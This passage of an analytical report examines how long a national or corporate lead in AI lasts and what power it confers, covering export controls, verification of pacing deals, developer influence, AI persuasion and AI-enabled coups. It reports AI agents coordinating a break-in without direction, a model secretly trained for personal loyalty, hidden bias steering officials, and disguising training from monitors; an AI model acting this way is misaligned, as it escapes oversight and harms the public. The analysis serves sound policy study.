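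Both conditions have become harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. The number of pairs of parts that could interfere with each other grows much faster, from some 45,000 in a machine with 300 parts to 45 billion in one with 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers still have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. At 5.9 defects per thousand lines, a rate the Gillis use as an example in War on the Rocks, the F-35's code would contain about 33,000 defects.

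Much of the know-how for fixing such problems is also tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. When the United States had to refurbish old nuclear warheads, it could no longer make one of the materials because few records existed and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Information from spies can also be hard to use. The Soviet Union obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not precise enough to produce them.

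Two cases cannot establish a general law, and these two differ in more than their dates. As The Diplomat's comparison with precision weapons suggests, a rearrangement of known parts may always have been easier to copy than new science. The theory also does little to explain followers who take a simpler route. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because simple countermeasures worked against the drones of the time. Three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and both armies have since used millions of drones, most of them far simpler than a fighter jet but able to do some of the same work.

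Complexity does little to protect a finished AI model, because a thief can copy and run it without knowing how to build one. The know-how for training the next model is better protected.

Automation could weaken that protection as well. Gilli and Gilli describe how the assembly line forced manufacturers to turn workers' unwritten skills into explicit instructions, which then spread to other industries. When AI agents take over research, some of the researchers' skill also ends up in instructions, records and the models themselves, all of which a spy can copy. Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. If that remains true, the people who direct the research will still hold knowledge that a spy cannot copy. But a developer that automates more of its research could lose more of its lead in a single theft.

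### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies a slower kind of lead, in which one country's economy overtakes another's over several decades. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, contrasts his theory with the older view that countries rise by dominating a few new industries. Ding gives more weight to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry, and to how widely a country uses them.

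The main example in Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is the rise of the United States. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a New Yorker review quoted by the book's publisher. But the country trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could apply new machinery in ordinary factories. *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding 2024) argues that such technologies raise productivity only after a long period of diffusion, so the first country to have one may gain little during its head start.

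A country with a weaker AI model can save more working time than its rival if more of its workers use the model. In a hypothetical case, the best model saves users 20 per cent of their working time and a tenth of the workforce uses it, so the country saves 2 per cent overall. A rival's model saves users only 15 per cent, but three-tenths of its workforce uses it, so the rival saves 4.5 per cent.

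On this theory, a country gains little economic power by being a few months ahead in automating AI research. Its economic power would depend on whether its hospitals, builders and small manufacturers make good use of the models over the following decades. Developers also sell their models abroad, so another country could benefit more than the one where the models were built.

Ding's evidence is good reason to doubt that a short lead will decide which economy is largest in 2050. It applies less to cyber operations, where a small agency can use a model before the rest of the country has adopted it. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, because AI systems can do some of the work of adoption, such as writing the software that connects them to a company's records. People would still have to decide how to reorganise their work, which took much of the time when factories adopted electric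 power.

### Famous leads and forgotten ones

| Case | Duration | What protected the lead | What the leader gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Scarce uranium, large plants and partial secrecy | Perhaps an earlier Japanese surrender; little bargaining power over the Soviet Union |
| HMS Dreadnought | 3–5 years | Very little | A few years with better ships, at the price of an obsolete fleet |
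| Codebreaking against Enigma | About 5 years, with gaps | Secrecy and German trust in the machine | Safer convoys, better planning and perhaps a shorter war |
| Stealth aircraft | 34 years until a foreign-built rival | Exact manufacture, software and tacit knowledge | Attacks on defended targets with very few losses |
| Precision weapons | About 30 years | Costly sensors, satellites and training | Far fewer bombs and aircraft needed for each target |

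Like the longest leads in industry, these cases are famous because they were exceptional, so they do not show how long a typical lead lasts. Many other inventions gave one army an edge for a few months before the enemy copied or countered them, and they rarely appear in lists like this one. Germany lost the Second World War despite having the first ballistic missile and some of the first jet fighters. According to Military Strategy Magazine, there were too few jets to have much effect on the Allied air forces, and the V-1 and V-2 missiles would have needed far more powerful warheads to change the politics of the war.

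A fair estimate of how long leads lasted would need a record of every important weapon that one state had first, including those that failed, those that no rival thought worth copying, and those kept secret. The public did not learn until the 1970s, almost thirty years after the war, that the Allies had broken Enigma, and governments may be hiding other leads today.

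## Political power between and within states

A lead in AI can bring political power without a war. A government whose companies are ahead may get better terms from other governments, and a company that is ahead may gain influence over its own government. Most public debate has been about the United States and China.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* describes two possible worlds. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American developer makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects democracies to set the rules for AI in this world. In the second, the gaps remain and Chinese models are a few months behind. China benefits more from AI than the United States does, because its government pushes companies and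 the army to adopt it quickly. Anthropic expects authoritarian governments to spread automated surveillance and censorship in this world.

Anthropic expects the present American lead of several months in AI to grow if the United States protects its advantage in chips. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to get more out of each chip. As AI systems take over research, it can also run more AI researchers. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese company Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also expects politics to widen the lead, because other countries would rather ally with the leader and buy its AI.

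A lasting shortage of compute is one of the few things that can make a lead keep growing, so the mechanism is plausible, but there is little sign of it in the measured lags. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, went from three months behind to four while American companies were buying enormous numbers of chips. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers smuggling or renting American chips and distilling American models. That may be right, but it also means that nobody has yet observed the compounding the paper predicts.

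Anthropic asks the US government to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on the machines that make chips. It also wants action against distillation and help in selling American AI abroad. All of this would help Anthropic's business by weakening competitors that undercut its prices and leaving more chips for American buyers, of which Anthropic is one of the largest. Its argument could still be correct, but because Anthropic would profit from the controls, its view alone is not enough to judge how well they would work.

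### Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, who studies how slowly general-purpose technologies spread, responded in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions. The most important is that a government whose model has a new military ability can put it into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics. He adds that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

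The evidence suggests that how soon a state can use a new AI model depends on the purpose. A cyber agency can start within months, as the NSA did with Mythos, but a first system that changes how military units fight probably takes years.

They also disagree about which country would adopt AI faster. Measurements support Ding. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and his own research finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry. Cloud use is only a rough guide to AI adoption, but Anthropic mostly cites government plans and army purchases, which are better evidence of intentions than of results.

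Ding is less convincing on automated research. He describes a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so such problems did not prevent an acceleration. Ding also makes fun of Anthropic's chief executive for predicting in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026–27. The company now says 2028, but a forecast that is off by a year or two may still be roughly right.

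Much of the disagreement about export controls is about these dates. Controls hold China back now, but they also give it a reason to build a chip industry that later controls could not restrict. If AI transforms national power by 2028, Chinese chips will come too late to matter. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding thinks likely, the United States may have delayed China only briefly and made it a stronger competitor.

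### What export controls can achieve

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in a report on automated AI research that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in access to it, because China also buys, smuggles and rents American chips. The institute attributes a US lead of about eight months to that tenfold advantage.

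IFP thinks tighter controls could widen the advantage in compute to well over 100-fold, which would add "several months" to the lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months. The total comes to between a year and a half and two years, and IFP's best case is over two years. The figure for distillation comes from the American AI industry, which wants the practice stopped. The compute figures are also uncertain. According to a study that Anthropic cites, tighter controls would leave the United States with only about 11 times as much compute as China. And IFP doesn't expect the second tenfold advantage to add more than the first, which gives little support to the idea that an advantage in compute compounds.

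The US government has now restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), in The National Law Review, describes a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil also need one, unless the customer is American.

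The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on similar chips. That run would take about five months on 750 chips, so the rule makes it impractical to rent enough chips for a frontier run without a licence. But the rule counts chips in one data centre or in several linked ones, so a company might still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites, which would be enough for small experiments or for running research agents.

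Congress may go further. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that three House committee chairmen want the annual defence bill to include four bills on chips and chipmaking machines. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip, under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Ding feared this, although Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

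### How a lead affects bargaining

Anthropic and IFP both argue that a longer lead would make it easier to manage the risks of AI. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half the usual pace for a year, but one secretly continues at full speed. The honest country makes six months' worth of normal progress while the other makes twelve. If the honest country started four months ahead, it ends up two months behind, but if it started 24 months ahead, it still leads by 18. A country with a long lead can therefore risk an agreement that it can't fully verify, or slow down without one.

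However, a country with a long lead has less reason to want an agreement. Its rival cannot yet build the most dangerous systems, so the leader gains little from the rival's promise not to build them. The rival may also refuse terms that would make its inferiority permanent, as the Soviet Union did during the American atomic monopoly. When two countries are almost level, each gains more from the other's restraint but also risks more if the other cheats.

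Anthropic says the prospects for talks with China are best when the American advantage is large, but gives no example of a technological lead having this effect. Ding doubts that a large lead makes AI safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of AI races, in which additional competitors sometimes reduce the danger. That result concerns the number of competitors, so it is only weak evidence about how far ahead the leader should be.

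American officials have so far mainly tried to keep their country's lead. Bessent called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Yet on 20 November he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he was under pressure at the time from growing technology outages in the United States. If that pressure changed his mind, fear of accidents did more to bring about cooperation than the American lead did.

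### The pacing letter and the talks with China

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. IFP points out that it gave no specific evidence for its three main claims: that developers are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good response.

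IFP considers the first claim plausible and the other two hard to measure, but wants the government to prepare anyway. The government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. If a developer crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. AI progress could still be much faster than it is today. Since research agents and customers compete for the same chips, the policy would make a developer give up some of its future lead in exchange for revenue now.

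Two countries that agreed on thresholds would also have to check on each other. They could measure how much electricity a data centre uses. A large training run makes thousands of chips draw power in step, while answering customers' requests usually produces a lower and more even load. They could also have developers keep records of their computations, so that inspectors could repeat a random sample. If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

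Automated research is harder to detect than training. An agent that writes research code uses a chip in much the same way as an agent that writes code for a customer. A power meter might therefore reveal a training run but not the AI agents that planned it. IFP acknowledges that a developer could also disguise training as ordinary use, though this would have drawbacks. It wants the government to build a data centre to test detection methods, and to use its talks with China to discuss which methods both sides might accept.

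Those talks have produced little in writing. In September Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a regular dialogue would also start by November. The dialogue was planned to include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

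After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would be broader than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control. According to KJZZ, Trump has not explained what the guardrails will be or when the two sides will negotiate them.

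Nothing announced so far limits how fast either country may automate AI research. Ding predicted that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if inspectors come to rely on devices built into the chips. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new American rule came out. It is too early to say whether he was wrong, because the two governments do not yet inspect each other's data centres.

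### Officials who depend on a developer

A developer can gain political influence at home if officials need its models to do their work or its knowledge to regulate it. Both kinds of dependence already exist to some degree. The Pentagon expected that replacing Claude would take months, and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read.

Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either cover developers' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what companies must report. The government also has few people to study this use. IFP wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 11 hours at its third-quarter rate. Ding notes that Anthropic has hired several former officials who shaped AI policy under Biden, and suggests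 that other experts hold back their criticism of the company because they hope to work there.

A developer might be able to use this dependence to get its way against the public interest, though this is conjecture. IFP compares the danger to that posed by the tobacco industry, which knew more than the public about the effects of smoking and used its money and political influence to mislead people. The gap in knowledge could be wider in AI if a developer's private models pull far ahead of the ones it sells. However, Anthropic could not impose its terms in its dispute with the Pentagon, even though it had one of the best models.

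It failed partly because the Pentagon could buy from its rivals, and competition of this kind is probably the best check at present. Courts are another check, though they also limit the government, as the California ruling in Anthropic's favour showed. Governments also control what a developer needs to grow. This includes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which a developer can't hide as it can a training method. According to IFP, New York has paused permits for new very large data centres, and 14 states are considering a moratorium.

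That control could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every developer except a favoured one. If a company had both the best model and the government's protection, neither its rivals nor the state would check its power.

### Persuasion

Developers could also use their models to change people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more telling because people had to give up money rather than just change an answer in a survey.

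An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), on which Hackenburg also worked, helps to explain where the ability comes from. The researchers tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue increased its persuasiveness by as much as 27 per cent. These methods had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring its arguments to each person. They worked largely by making the models present more information, but they also made the models less accurate.

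This suggests that a lead in general ability brings only a limited lead in persuasion. A political party with an open-weight model and some training data could do much of what a frontier developer can. Its opponents could do the same, so some of the effects might cancel out. Outside an experiment, people can also ignore a chatbot that brings up politics.

Chan and colleagues worry about a different use, in which someone with secret access to a frontier system targets a few key decision-makers. No public experiment has tested this on ministers or judges, who have advisers and opponents to argue the other side. But if officials ask a developer's model for advice every day, the developer has an opportunity to influence them that ordinary lobbyists lack. A slight bias on one subject, spread over thousands of answers, would be hard to notice in any single conversation. Officials could look for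 it by asking several developers' models the same questions. Developers could also publish the rules they train their models to follow, though outsiders would still need to test whether the models follow them.

### Ruling without cooperation

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin in March 1920, many civil servants refused to work for them, the central bank refused to pay out money, and workers began a general strike. The coup collapsed within days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection against coups by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

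Suppose a coup needs ten institutions to cooperate, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 11 per cent. If obedient AI systems replace seven of them, the chance that the remaining three all cooperate is about 51 per cent. Real institutions influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but each institution that a ruler can do without is one fewer that could make the coup fail.

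Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. First, a head of government could openly require AI systems to obey him personally. Second, someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and the model could pass this loyalty on to successors it helps build. Automated research makes this harder to detect because fewer people see how each model is developed. Third, a small group could keep for itself a model that is unusually good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A private lead matters most for this third danger.

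Anthropic makes a similar argument about China in *2028*, saying that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that AI may remove this limit. Replacing enforcers with AI would work in any country whose leader controlled enough AI systems.

No government or company is known to have attempted such a coup. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of AI agents can coordinate a break-in without people directing them, but OpenAI had not ordered it. Agents might not obey someone planning a coup either. Replacing police officers and soldiers would also require robots or weapons that work reliably without people, and these are still conjecture at the scale a coup would need.

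A coup can succeed or fail in days, so a lead in AI of a few months might be enough to carry one out. Preparing for it would take much longer, because a ruler would first have to put AI systems in charge of weapons, police work and payments, and armed forces may take years to install their first such system. Legislators and courts could use that time to require AI systems in government to follow the law, as Chan and colleagues suggest, and to get their own AI tools for overseeing the executive. The armed forces could buy from several developers so that one corrupted model would not control everything.

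Competition among AI developers is a weaker check on a government than on a developer, because a government can switch suppliers when one refuses. The Pentagon did this after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance of Americans. A developer's refusal has more effect when no rival will do the same work.

Employees can also refuse. IFP wants legal protection for those who report dangerous practices, and the July letter showed that many are willing to disagree with their employers in public. They have influence because developers still need them to build new models. A developer that had fully automated its research could lose most of them and continue its work.
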